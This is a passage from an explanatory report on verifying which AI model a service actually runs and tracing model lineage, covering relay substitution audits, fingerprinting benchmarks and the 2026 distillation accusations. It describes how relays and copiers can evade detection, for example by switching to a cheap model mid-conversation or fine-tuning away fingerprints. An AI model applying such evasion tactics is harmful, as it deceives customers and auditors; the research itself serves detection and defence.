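| Only the formatting kept | 73.1% |
| Summarised | 58.1% |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1% |

Word choice matters a lot. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But the models also differed in what they chose to write about and in how much detail, which is probably why so much survived translation. (An investigator would have to know that someone had translated the text, and train the classifier on translations.)

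Models from the same developer are harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% across four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing. This makes dishonest relays harder to detect, because an obvious cheap substitute for a large model is a smaller one from the same family.

### Questions that models answer differently

An investigator who can choose the prompts needs fewer replies. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that asking a model its name doesn't work well. OpenChat 3.5 called itself ChatGPT, and Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4. Such mistakes usually happen because developers trained the model on another model's replies. A relay can also use the system prompt to make a substitute give the claimed model's name. But a wrong answer can still help identify a model that gives it consistently.

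Pasquini and colleagues tried about 50 prompts, including questions about the model's creator or training data, requests the model should refuse, controversial questions such as whether climate change is real, and sentences that mix languages. They selected eight that worked well together. A small neural network converts the eight prompts and their replies into a list of 384 numbers. The network is trained to produce similar lists for the same model and different lists for different models. To identify an unknown model, the investigator looks for the closest list in a database of known models. The investigator can add new models to the database without retraining the network.

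With this method, LLMmap recognised 81.2% of models that were in the database but that the network had never trained on. A simpler version, which trained on all 42 candidate models and could only choose among them, was right 95.3% of the time. Both tests used system prompts and sampling settings that did not occur in training. The simpler version did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused with a fine-tuned derivative. LLMmap does not reliably identify the parents of derivative models. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it for this purpose, it ranked the right parent first in only 5 of 22 cases.

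A relay that recognises these prompts could block them or forward them to the genuine model. Pasquini and colleagues found that interfering with the replies to two kinds of prompt cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but using other kinds of prompt restored most of it.

Factual questions are harder to spot. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions whose numerical answers are at the edge of their knowledge. Two models may both give the correct boiling point for water but different values for an obscure compound. The test flagged all 155 substitutions tried across 16 services and none of the same-model controls. In an audit of six relay platforms, 7 of 27 platform-model combinations did not match the official service.

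Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used LLMmap to check eight models at each of three relays. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. At two relays, for example, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. They also ran LLMmap on six services they had set up themselves, three of them honest. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. At a 3% error rate, 24 checks of honest services would produce about one false alarm, so ordinary error is unlikely to explain all 11.

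Some of the 11 are weak evidence of cheating, though. One relay's GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5, and another's GPT-4o-mini looked like GPT-4o. A relay has little reason to serve a better model than the customer paid for, so LLMmap may have confused closely related models.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are odd in the opposite way. LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three relays, even though its medical score had collapsed there. Either LLMmap missed three substitutions, or the relays served the right model in a way that made its answers worse. They might have cut off part of the prompt or reply, which *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists as a hidden fault of some services.

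Zhang, Jiang and colleagues accept that a match is evidence, but not proof, of which model replied, and that it does not show the operator's intent. Some relays buy their access from other resellers, so their operators may not know about a substitution.

### Comparing two sets of replies

A customer may only need to detect that a relay has substituted another model, without identifying the substitute. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts several times to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, then test whether both sets of replies could come from the same probability distribution.

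Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It compares how similar replies are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

MMD = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour, and two replies have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. The genuine model answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the suspect gives each answer half the time. Two genuine replies agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two suspect replies agree with probability 0.5, as do a genuine reply and a suspect one. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be 0 if the suspect gave each answer as often as the genuine model does.

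Long replies are almost never identical, so Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. With a limited number of replies, the MMD is rarely exactly 0, even for identical models. To see how large it gets by chance, the investigator can repeatedly mix the two sets of replies, split them at random and recalculate the MMD. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits with an MMD at least as high as the original MMD.

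With an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked. It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, except swaps between closely related Llama models, of which it detected about three quarters. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that the replies from 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights.

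Quantization, a watermark or a wrongly implemented sampling setting can change the distribution and cause a positive result even if no one substituted another model. One company's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but the test could not show why.

The evidence on quantization is mixed. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) report detection rates below 20% for quantized substitutes, usually near 5%. They also found that the same model can give quite different results on different serving software, even at a reputable provider. In the controlled trial by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, the test missed 18.67% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases.

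### Changing models in the middle of a conversation

*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) shows that a model continuing a conversation begun by another model picks up some of that model's style. This contradicts these methods' assumption that a model's habits stay the same throughout a conversation.

A relay could exploit this to save money. The services keep no memory between messages, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation again each time, and later messages cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of all input tokens. A relay that used the genuine model for the first four turns and a cheap one for the last four would cut its bill by 52% to 61%.

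Tian trained a classifier on 11 models' replies and flagged a reply if its score for the claimed model was lower than about 95% of that model's own replies. In practice, this wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of genuine replies. The table gives the share of substitute replies that the classifier caught at the fifth turn, first when the substitute had written the whole conversation and then when it had just taken over:

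| Claimed model | Substitute | Whole conversation | After taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | MiniMax M3 | 68% | 45% |

Most substitutes were much harder to detect behind Claude than behind GPT-6.1 Sol. When Tian retrained the classifier on conversations in which one model had taken over from another, detection of DeepSeek behind Claude rose from 72% to 83%. Detection of MiniMax, which was not in the training data, stayed at 55%.

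The classifier's score is the logarithm of the odds that the claimed model wrote a reply. Taking over a conversation raised a substitute's score by 6.5 on average, which multiplies the odds by nearly 700. To find the cause, Tian changed the earlier replies but kept the user's next message the same. When another model reworded the earlier replies, the substitute's score fell by 2.7 or 4.3, depending on which model reworded them. When they were rewritten in a third model's style, the substitute's replies became more like the third model's. The content stayed roughly the same, so the substitute must have been imitating the style. Only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences occurred in the earlier conversation, so it was not simply copying phrases.

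Chosen prompts had the opposite weakness. Tian interrupted conversations to ask models to do things like flip a coin or pick a random digit. Models strongly prefer certain answers to such requests, and these preferences exposed every substitute, even after it had taken over from another model. But the preferences also changed during conversations in which the model had not been replaced. Gemma-3-27B picked 3 as its random digit 94% of the time at the start of a chat, but picked 7 in 77% of cases in a long conversation.

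An auditor who had collected reference answers only from new chats would therefore have wrongly accused honest relays. The random-number test flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and the genuine Gemma in all of them. Model equality testing did worse, rejecting each of the nine honest models in 55% to 100% of repetitions. Tian's simplified version of Fang and colleagues' number questions was more accurate, catching 97% of substitutes after a takeover and flagging 3% of honest conversations.

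### Ranking a reply among genuine ones

Tian's solution, Lineup, collects the reference replies from the same conversation. At each tested turn, the auditor sends the full conversation so far to the developer's official service, usually four times. A classifier scores the official replies and the relay's reply on how closely each resembles the claimed model, and the auditor records where the relay's reply ranks among them.

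If the relay is honest, all five replies come from the same model under the same conditions, so each is equally likely to rank lowest. This holds however good or bad the classifier is. The shuffled-weights test in the Pangu section uses the same reasoning. With m official replies and no ties, the p-value for one turn is

u = (number of official replies that score lower than the relay's + V) / (m + 1)

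V is a random number between 0 and 1 that spreads the result evenly over the range. With four official replies, a relay reply that ranks last gets a u between 0 and 0.2. Even a substitute that always ranked last would get a u below 0.05 only a quarter of the time, so one turn is not enough.

The auditor therefore combines several turns by Fisher's method. With four turns, the auditor flags the conversation if −2 Σ ln u exceeds 15.5, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose V is 0.5 each time. If the relay's reply ranks last in all four turns, each u is 0.1 and the total is 18.4, so the auditor flags the conversation. If it ranks last twice and second to last twice, the total is 14.0, and the auditor does not flag it.

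In tests with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, Lineup wrongly flagged 9 of 160 honest conversations, or 5.6%. After four turns, it detected 81% of 240 conversations with a substitute model. Checking a conversation cost about $0.45 for Claude and $0.12 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The 81% is an average over six pairs of models and is not directly comparable with the 72% in the table, which is for a single reply. When DeepSeek replaced Claude Sonnet, Lineup detected the swap only 62% of the time, the same as an ordinary threshold on the classifier's scores over the same four turns. But Tian set that threshold using honest conversations recorded at the same time, which an auditor would rarely have. Lineup's main advantage is that it keeps false accusations rare without such conversations. A more complex version, which uses MMD instead of ranks, detected every substitute with a false-positive rate of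 5%.

A relay can still make detection harder. In experiments with open-weight models, Tian simulated a relay that had a 25% chance of replacing each later reply, and Lineup detected only about 35% of these conversations after eight turns. Another simulated relay, built with knowledge of the auditor's scoring method, generated eight candidates for each reply and sent the most convincing one. This lowered detection from 90% to 78%.

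Lineup also requires access to the official service. *DiFR* (2025) summarises an earlier ranking test that compares a service with a copy of the model on the auditor's own machine, but nobody outside Anthropic can run Claude that way. Many people use relays because the developer does not serve their country, so they would need somebody elsewhere to run Lineup for them.

### System prompts, random sampling and updates

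Relays and other services often add their own system prompts, which can make an honest service look dishonest. According to *We Fed Claude Code's System Prompt to GPT*, a blog post on Tosea.ai, the long system prompts of coding tools shifted a GPT model's random-number choices about as far as switching to a different model would. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, by White and two colleagues (2026), used ordinary conversations to tell apart agents with different system prompts. Their method had an AUC of 0.768 for prompts it had not encountered before, and 0.943 when they combined 50 conversations from each agent.

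Random sampling is less of a problem for classifiers. Sun and colleagues trained one to tell apart replies that the same Llama model had produced with different sampling methods, and its accuracy never exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. So changing these settings leaves a model's writing habits mostly intact. In Tian's tests with open-weight models, Lineup usually tolerated a different temperature or an added system prompt when a classifier scored the replies. When Tian instead scored them by their exact probability under the claimed model, Lineup rejected every conversation with a changed temperature. Such a rejection may be useful if a contract specifies the settings, but it does not show that a relay used the wrong model.

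Developers also update their models, so old reference replies can become misleading. Model equality testing can detect these changes by comparing a service's current replies with its earlier ones. In one of Tian's trials, the official replies were two to four days newer than the relay's, and Lineup flagged 3 of 24 honest Claude conversations. Tian attributes the flags to the delay. But a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag three or more of 24 honest conversations about 12% of the time, and this trial also used a different reasoning setting. Collecting the official and relay replies at the same time is sensible, but it is unclear how quickly references go out of date.

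### The resemblance between Claude Fable 5 and Chinese models

In July 2026, an amateur analysis found that Claude Fable 5 resembled Kimi, Qwen and GLM models. As with similar weights, the resemblance alone does not show whether anyone copied, or who copied whom.

Two experiments by Sun and colleagues show how hard it can be to identify a model from its replies. They trained a classifier without Grok's replies, then tested it on them. It attributed 82.8% to ChatGPT, the closest model among its options. They also fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues. This reduced a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, although neither model had been trained on the other's replies.

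The resemblance between Fable 5 and the Chinese models could have arisen in the same way if they all learned from similar text. The Chinese developers could also have trained their models on Claude's replies, or Anthropic could have trained Claude on the Chinese models' replies. Distillation leaves other evidence, which a later section covers. Release dates are only weak evidence of which model learned from the other, because a Chinese model older than Fable 5 could have learned from an earlier Claude model with similar habits.

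Where an analyst gets the replies also matters. Replies that a relay labels "Claude Fable 5" may resemble those of a Kimi, Qwen or GLM model because the relay is serving one of those models instead.

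## How derivation tests hold up in LeaFBench

Replies alone are weak evidence of where a model came from, but tests that look inside a model can also give very different results between studies. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) report that REEF, which compares two models' internal activity, matched all 48 derivatives in their trial to the right family. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports that at the usual threshold REEF also classified every pair of unrelated models as related. Both results can be true because Xu and Sheng tested only which of six families each derivative resembled most, so REEF could pick the right family every time while also giving unrelated models high scores.

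Researchers also choose which alterations to test. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six earlier evaluations. HuRef's evaluation covered fine-tuning and merging but not quantization. LLMmap's covered system prompts but no quantized or merged models. TRAP, which searches for a prompt that makes the original model give a chosen answer, was tested on no fine-tuned models except instruction-tuned ones. Shao and colleagues therefore built LeaFBench, a benchmark that tests every method on the same cases.

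### 149 versions of seven model families

LeaFBench covers seven families of open-weight models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, TinyLlama and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Shao and colleagues collected 65 checkpoints from Hugging Face, including versions that people had fine-tuned, quantized, merged or distilled. They created another 84 instances by running the instruction-tuned models with changes such as a role-playing prompt, different sampling settings, or retrieval, which adds passages from an outside source to the prompt. The paper counts 13 techniques, but one of the 13 categories in its tables is the unaltered pre-trained model.

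In LeaFBench, a test must judge whether each of 149 instances is related to each of 13 original models, which makes 1,937 pairs. The results below come from the latest version, dated November 2025.

The main measure is AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For accusations, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate matters more. TRAP had a higher AUC than model equality testing (0.712 against 0.654) but found fewer derivatives at that false-positive rate (22.7% against 35.6%). The paper also reports the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between the scores of related and unrelated pairs, relative to their spread.

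Accuracy is misleading here because, with seven families, only about one pair in seven is related. A test that labeled every pair "unrelated" would be right about 86% of the time, slightly more often than LLMmap, whose accuracy was 84.4%.

### Weights against replies

HuRef had an AUC of 0.994 and found 94.3% of derivatives at a 1% false-positive rate. The standard-deviation curves that HonestAGI used against Huawei scored slightly higher, with an AUC of 0.995. The main doubt in the Pangu dispute was whether these curves can separate independent models with similar designs. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 have almost the same architecture, and the curve method still ranked the relatives of each above all unrelated models. However, Meta and Mistral presumably used different training recipes, so this doesn't show how the method would perform if one developer closely followed another's recipe.

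Of the 149 instances, 84 have exactly the same weights as an instruction-tuned model, because changing a prompt doesn't change the weights. These are easy cases for a weight test. *SELF* (2025) left them out and used only the 65 checkpoints, which may partly explain why HuRef found only 88.8% of derivatives. The paper's own method, which compares singular values and eigenvalues computed from the attention weights, found 97.9%. Its main failure was dot-v2.7, a merge that contains very little of TinyLlama. HuRef and REEF also missed that model.

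Black-box tests did far worse, with AUCs of 0.581 to 0.712 and detection rates of 23% to 36%. Changing a model's weights usually reduced the tests' performance more than changing its prompt. Model equality testing had an AUC of 0.699 on suspect models that used retrieval but only 0.505 on fine-tuned ones. It was designed to detect any difference between two services, not to identify derivatives, and fine-tuning is supposed to change a model's behavior.

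TRAP had the highest AUC of the four methods, but it took about three hours to process four models, while HuRef and REEF each took less than a minute. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) also notes that TRAP needs white-box access to the original model, but not to the suspect model.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, improved on these results by measuring how replies change when a prompt changes. They take the openings of four programming tasks and make four misspelt versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters. They collect ten replies to each of the 20 prompts and convert the replies into vectors. For every misspelling i, they compute the direction rᵢ in which the average reply moves. The score for models S and T is

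τ = (1/16) Σ (rᵢ,S − r̄_S) · (rᵢ,T − r̄_T)

where r̄ is a model's average direction. Subtracting it removes whatever all the misspellings have in common. SetPrint had an AUC of 0.776, which fell to 0.494 when Han and colleagues shuffled the misspellings of one model, so the evidence lies in how the two models react to the same mistake. But at a 1% false-positive rate it found only 40.3% of derivatives.

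### REEF and the similarity of unrelated models

REEF feeds the same 200 inputs to both models and records the hidden state of the last token at one layer. It then compares the two sets of hidden states using CKA, the comparison of dot products that AWM applies to weights, so reordering or rotating the hidden state doesn't change the score.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* identifies two problems, one of which is a statistical bias in CKA. Two tables of unrelated random numbers, each with 200 rows and 8,192 columns, have a CKA of 0.976. Long random rows are nearly at right angles, so almost all the dot products between rows in a table are close to zero, except those of each row with itself. Both tables therefore have similar patterns of dot products, which produces the high score. A corrected formula lowers it to 0.001.

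The correction does not solve the other problem, which is that unrelated language models really do represent text similarly. Seven separately pre-trained models, three of them Qwen models, had corrected scores of 0.61 to 0.80 with one another. When random weights replaced the trained ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training had made most of these models more alike. Qwen3-1.7B was even closer to the separately trained Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

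REEF's results in LeaFBench fit this explanation. Its AUC was 0.896, so derivatives usually scored higher than unrelated models, but the scores overlapped enough that REEF found only 63.4% of derivatives at a 1% false-positive rate. A fixed threshold of 0.5 can't separate the two groups when unrelated models routinely score above it.

### Refusal vectors

Xu and Sheng look at one particular part of a model's internal activity: the difference between harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones. They run about 5,000 prompts of each kind through the model and average the last token's hidden state at every layer. The refusal vector of a layer is

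r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

where the μs are the two averages. The fingerprint is the average of these vectors over the middle 90% of layers, and Xu and Sheng compare two fingerprints by cosine similarity.

The method assigned all 76 derivatives in the main trial to the correct one of six families. The derivatives were quantized, fine-tuned or merged models, or models with adapters. Eight independently trained models had similarities close to zero with one another, so a threshold of 0.2 would have rejected all of them as unrelated.

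The similarity fell to 0.47 and 0.50 for two models whose makers had removed or weakened their refusals. Those scores are still well above zero, and Xu and Sheng suggest treating such a drop as a sign that someone has tampered with a model's safety training. A pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B was even less similar to other members of its family, scoring only 0.29 to 0.34.

Reordering the hidden state is probably a more serious weakness. Refusal vectors of unrelated models score near zero in similarity partly because their positions don't correspond, as with normalization weights. Shuffling a copied model's positions would also bring its score near zero, without affecting its refusals. Xu and Sheng did not test this, and their method has no step to undo the shuffling.

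### TrFP: how far each layer moves the hidden state

TrFP, the method proposed in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* in October 2026, avoids comparing positions altogether. It follows the last token's hidden state through the network and measures how far each layer moves it. For layer l, the relative size of the move is

ρ = ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

where h(l) is the hidden state before the layer and h(l+1) the one after it. If a layer changes (3, 4) to (3, 7), the move has length 3 and the original vector length 5, so ρ is 0.6. Swapping the two positions gives (4, 3) and (7, 3), and ρ is still 0.6.

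For each of 200 inputs, the method records ρ, its change from the previous layer, and the total distance from the starting point. It subtracts each layer's average over the inputs, to leave only the differences between inputs, and rescales the result. It then compares the two models' values by cosine similarity, matching layers by relative depth if one model has more.

The paper tests TrFP against two weight comparisons from the HuRef study. PCS compares the weights position by position, and ICS compares HuRef's matrix products.

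TrFP scored all six fine-tuned derivatives of Llama-2-7B above 0.999, including two that were trained on another 500 billion and 700 billion tokens. For those two, PCS fell to about 0.5 and ICS to less than 0.02. For six pruned versions of Llama-2-7B, some of which were trained further, PCS was at most 0.03 and ICS was 0.29 to 0.57. TrFP was 0.88 to 0.91 for five of them and 0.9996 for the sixth. The sixth score may be an error, because that model was fine-tuned from one that scored only 0.91.

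Results on quantized models were mixed. PCS could not read the quantized format. ICS was above 0.97 for two models but 0.007 for OLMo-2-7B, while TrFP ranged from 0.83 to 0.92. On merged models, the weight tests scored highest. Between a merged model and its three parents, PCS was about 0.999, ICS 0.93 to 0.95 and TrFP about 0.80.

Unrelated models averaged 0.25 with TrFP but only 0.003 with ICS, so an ICS score of 0.29 is stronger evidence of a relationship than it looks, though a score below 0.02 is still weak evidence. With a threshold of 0.5, TrFP classified all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly, while ICS missed about 6% of the related pairs. A lower threshold would probably have caught some of those.

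### Agreement on the next token

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) presented Model Provenance Testing at the NeurIPS conference in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. The test needs only the models' replies. An investigator gives the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models the same unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and compares only the next token each model chooses. The similarity of two models is the share of sentences on which they choose the same token.

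There is no fixed threshold. The suspect has to agree with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control model. Suppose it agrees with the parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with one control on 45%. The usual z-test gives

z = (0.50 − 0.45) / √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 / 3,000) ≈ 3.9

which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 attempts. With only 300 prompts, z would be about 1.2, which is not significant.

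Each control needs its own test, so Nikolić and colleagues correct for the number of tests using the Holm–Bonferroni method. They sort the p-values of the m tests from lowest to highest and compare the first with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05. They report descent only if every test passes.

The researchers tested this on two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total. One has ten pre-trained models with 1 to 4 billion weights and 100 fine-tuned derivatives. The other has smaller models, including 383 derivatives of 57 pre-trained ones, though the researchers had to infer some of these relationships from names or similar weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision (the share of positive results that were correct) was 90% to 95%, and recall (the share of derivatives found) was 80% to 90%.

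On the benchmark of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. A larger sample reveals faint traces of descent, but it also makes small similarities between unrelated models statistically significant. The 5% limit applies to the claim that the suspect resembles one model more than the controls, not to the claim that it descends from that model.

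The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones. Two medical models may often agree just because both were trained on medical data, so an investigator needs other medical models as controls.

Results also depend heavily on the prompt format. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) later ran Model Provenance Testing on 56 checkpoints. Its AUC was 0.988 when every model received plain text, but 0.556 when chat models received the same prompts in their usual chat format. An outsider testing a commercial chatbot normally can't choose plain text. Prompt format may also help explain why black-box tests in LeaFBench did worse when the original was a pre-trained model. LLMmap, for example, had an AUC of 0.810 for instruction-tuned Gemma 2 but 0.257 for the pre-trained version, although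 Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-trained models' more varied replies.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin's own method uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently answers wrongly and that an unrelated model rarely answers the same way. It uses wrong answers because shared mistakes are more revealing than shared knowledge. The method had an AUC of 0.967 on the 56 checkpoints and found 87.8% of relatives at a 1% false-positive rate. They have not published results for it on LeaFBench. Because the questions are public, a copier could train a model to answer them differently.

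### Results by type of change

The table gives AUCs for the methods Shao and colleagues ran on LeaFBench. The figures in the last three rows come from each method's own evaluation and use other measures, so they can't be compared with the AUCs. "Untested" means nobody has published a separate result.

| Method | Measure | Fine-tuning | Quantization | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
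| HuRef | AUC | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Standard-deviation curves | AUC | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| REEF | AUC | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.936 | 0.843 |
| TRAP | AUC | 0.619 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.567 |
| Model equality testing | AUC | 0.505 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| LLMmap | AUC | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| Refusal vectors | similarity | 0.68–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.53–0.63 |
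| TrFP | similarity | above 0.999 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.80–0.81 | untested |
| Model Provenance Testing | recall | 89% | untested | untested | untested |

The distillation column is easy to misread. LeaFBench lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as a relative of Qwen2.5-14B, from whose weights it started, and not of DeepSeek-R1, the teacher that wrote its training examples. HuRef's perfect score therefore shows that it recognises a student's original weights after distillation, and says nothing about whether it could find the teacher. (The figure for refusal vectors compares one distilled Llama model with four other derivatives of the same base.)

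### Cases outside the benchmark

The largest models in LeaFBench have 14 billion weights, while Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion and Solar Open more than 100 billion. Xu and Sheng included a 70-billion-weight Llama model, but Nikolić and colleagues tested nothing larger than 4 billion. All seven model families in LeaFBench are dense, so it has no case of upcycling, the method HonestAGI accused Huawei of using. It also has no category for pruning.

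LeaFBench also does not show how detection declines over a long chain of changes. Some of its models have gone through several, such as instruction tuning followed by quantization, but each is listed under a single heading. The TrFP study provides limited evidence from pruned Llama models. ICS fell from 0.45 after pruning to 0.29 after further training and stayed there after fine-tuning, while TrFP remained at about 0.88 throughout. Repeated merging could be harder to trace, because an ancestor's share might become as small as TinyLlama's in dot-v2.7.

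The evidence on false positives is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. Seven families can be paired in only 21 ways, and the hundreds of unrelated pairs are variations on those 21. The tests also provide little evidence about which model was derived from the other. The evaluations of TrFP and *Stemma* count any two members of a family as related, even if the supposed original is the instruction-tuned model and the suspect is the pre-trained model it was tuned from.

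LeaFBench includes only two simple ways to hide a model's identity: using a small model to rewrite each prompt, and adding random noise to the scores from which the model picks its next token. A determined copier has better options, such as attacks designed for particular black-box fingerprints, which evaded those fingerprints with little loss of quality in research cited by Shao and colleagues. Paraphrasing every reply with a second model can also work, but it slows the service.

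The TrFP study simulated a copier who knows the method but not the owner's 200 inputs. The copier fine-tuned two models to lower their similarity to the originals on a different set of inputs. Similarity fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value, on that set but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's inputs. Stronger attempts damaged the models' performance. The protection therefore depends on keeping the inputs secret, as with planted questions.

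## Tracing a model's teacher in the 2026 distillation accusations

A lineage test can recognise the weights that a distilled student started from, as HuRef did in LeaFBench, but it gives no information about the teacher. The teacher's identity became a diplomatic issue in 2026, when American AI companies, and later three US security agencies, accused Chinese developers of training models on replies from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic's published evidence came from records of who had sent the prompts. Researchers also developed tests for traces of the teacher in the student itself.

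### The accusations

TechInformed reports that OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 12 February, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. According to Lawfare, Google reported a 100,000-query attack on Gemini the same month. Anthropic published the fullest account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It attributed about four fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek.

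Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports on an April memo in which White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), which named six companies and called distillation the core of their AI strategy. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described new campaigns by seven companies.

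| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | In the US advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July | yes |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | yes |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | yes |
| MiniMax | 13 million | named, no count | yes |
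| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | no |
| SenseTime | not named | named, no count | no |
| StepFun | not named | not named | yes |

The September counts cover periods of different lengths. Per day, DeepSeek's 12.1 million comes to about 860,000, roughly half of Alibaba's average.

### What account records can prove

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used relays, the resellers discussed earlier. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the suspicious prompts with other customers' requests. To link accounts to a company, Anthropic compared the IP addresses, metadata and infrastructure behind their requests. In some cases, other firms had seen the same activity on their platforms.

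The accounts attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, which suggests a single operator but doesn't identify it. Anthropic says it traced these accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek through request metadata, and that in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax campaign was consistent with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, the MiniMax accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours, but other heavy users of Claude might have done the same.

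Records like these can help show who was responsible, which no test of a model can establish. Anthropic has not published the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Shared relays also make attribution harder. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a pool of accounts doesn't necessarily belong to one company.

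A company that queries Claude may also use the replies for purposes other than training. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of them. Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for internal software development. The totals may therefore include many exchanges that never became training data. They can also miss some that did, because SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Anthropic's logs would link those conversations to the original users.

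Sometimes the logs do contain evidence of training. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and launch and monitor training runs, so the prompts would have described the training. Anthropic states that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows. Anthropic does not describe testing a suspected student model in either account.

The US agencies' findings on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models and the skills that the companies allegedly copied, but do not describe any comparison between a student model's output and its teacher's. ExecutiveGov reports that the advisory also gives signs that organisations can use to detect distillation of their models. These signs would help a provider find suspicious customers, which is a different task from showing what a finished model learned.

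### Teachers newer than their students

The advisory lists twelve American models from which DeepSeek allegedly drew training data for V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the listed models came out later, including Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July) and GPT-5 (August), so they cannot have supplied training data for the original versions.

These models could have taught later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek kept updating under the same names, with a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May and V3.2 in December. But the agencies say the collection took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out after that, at the end of September. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which don't exactly match any OpenAI model name.

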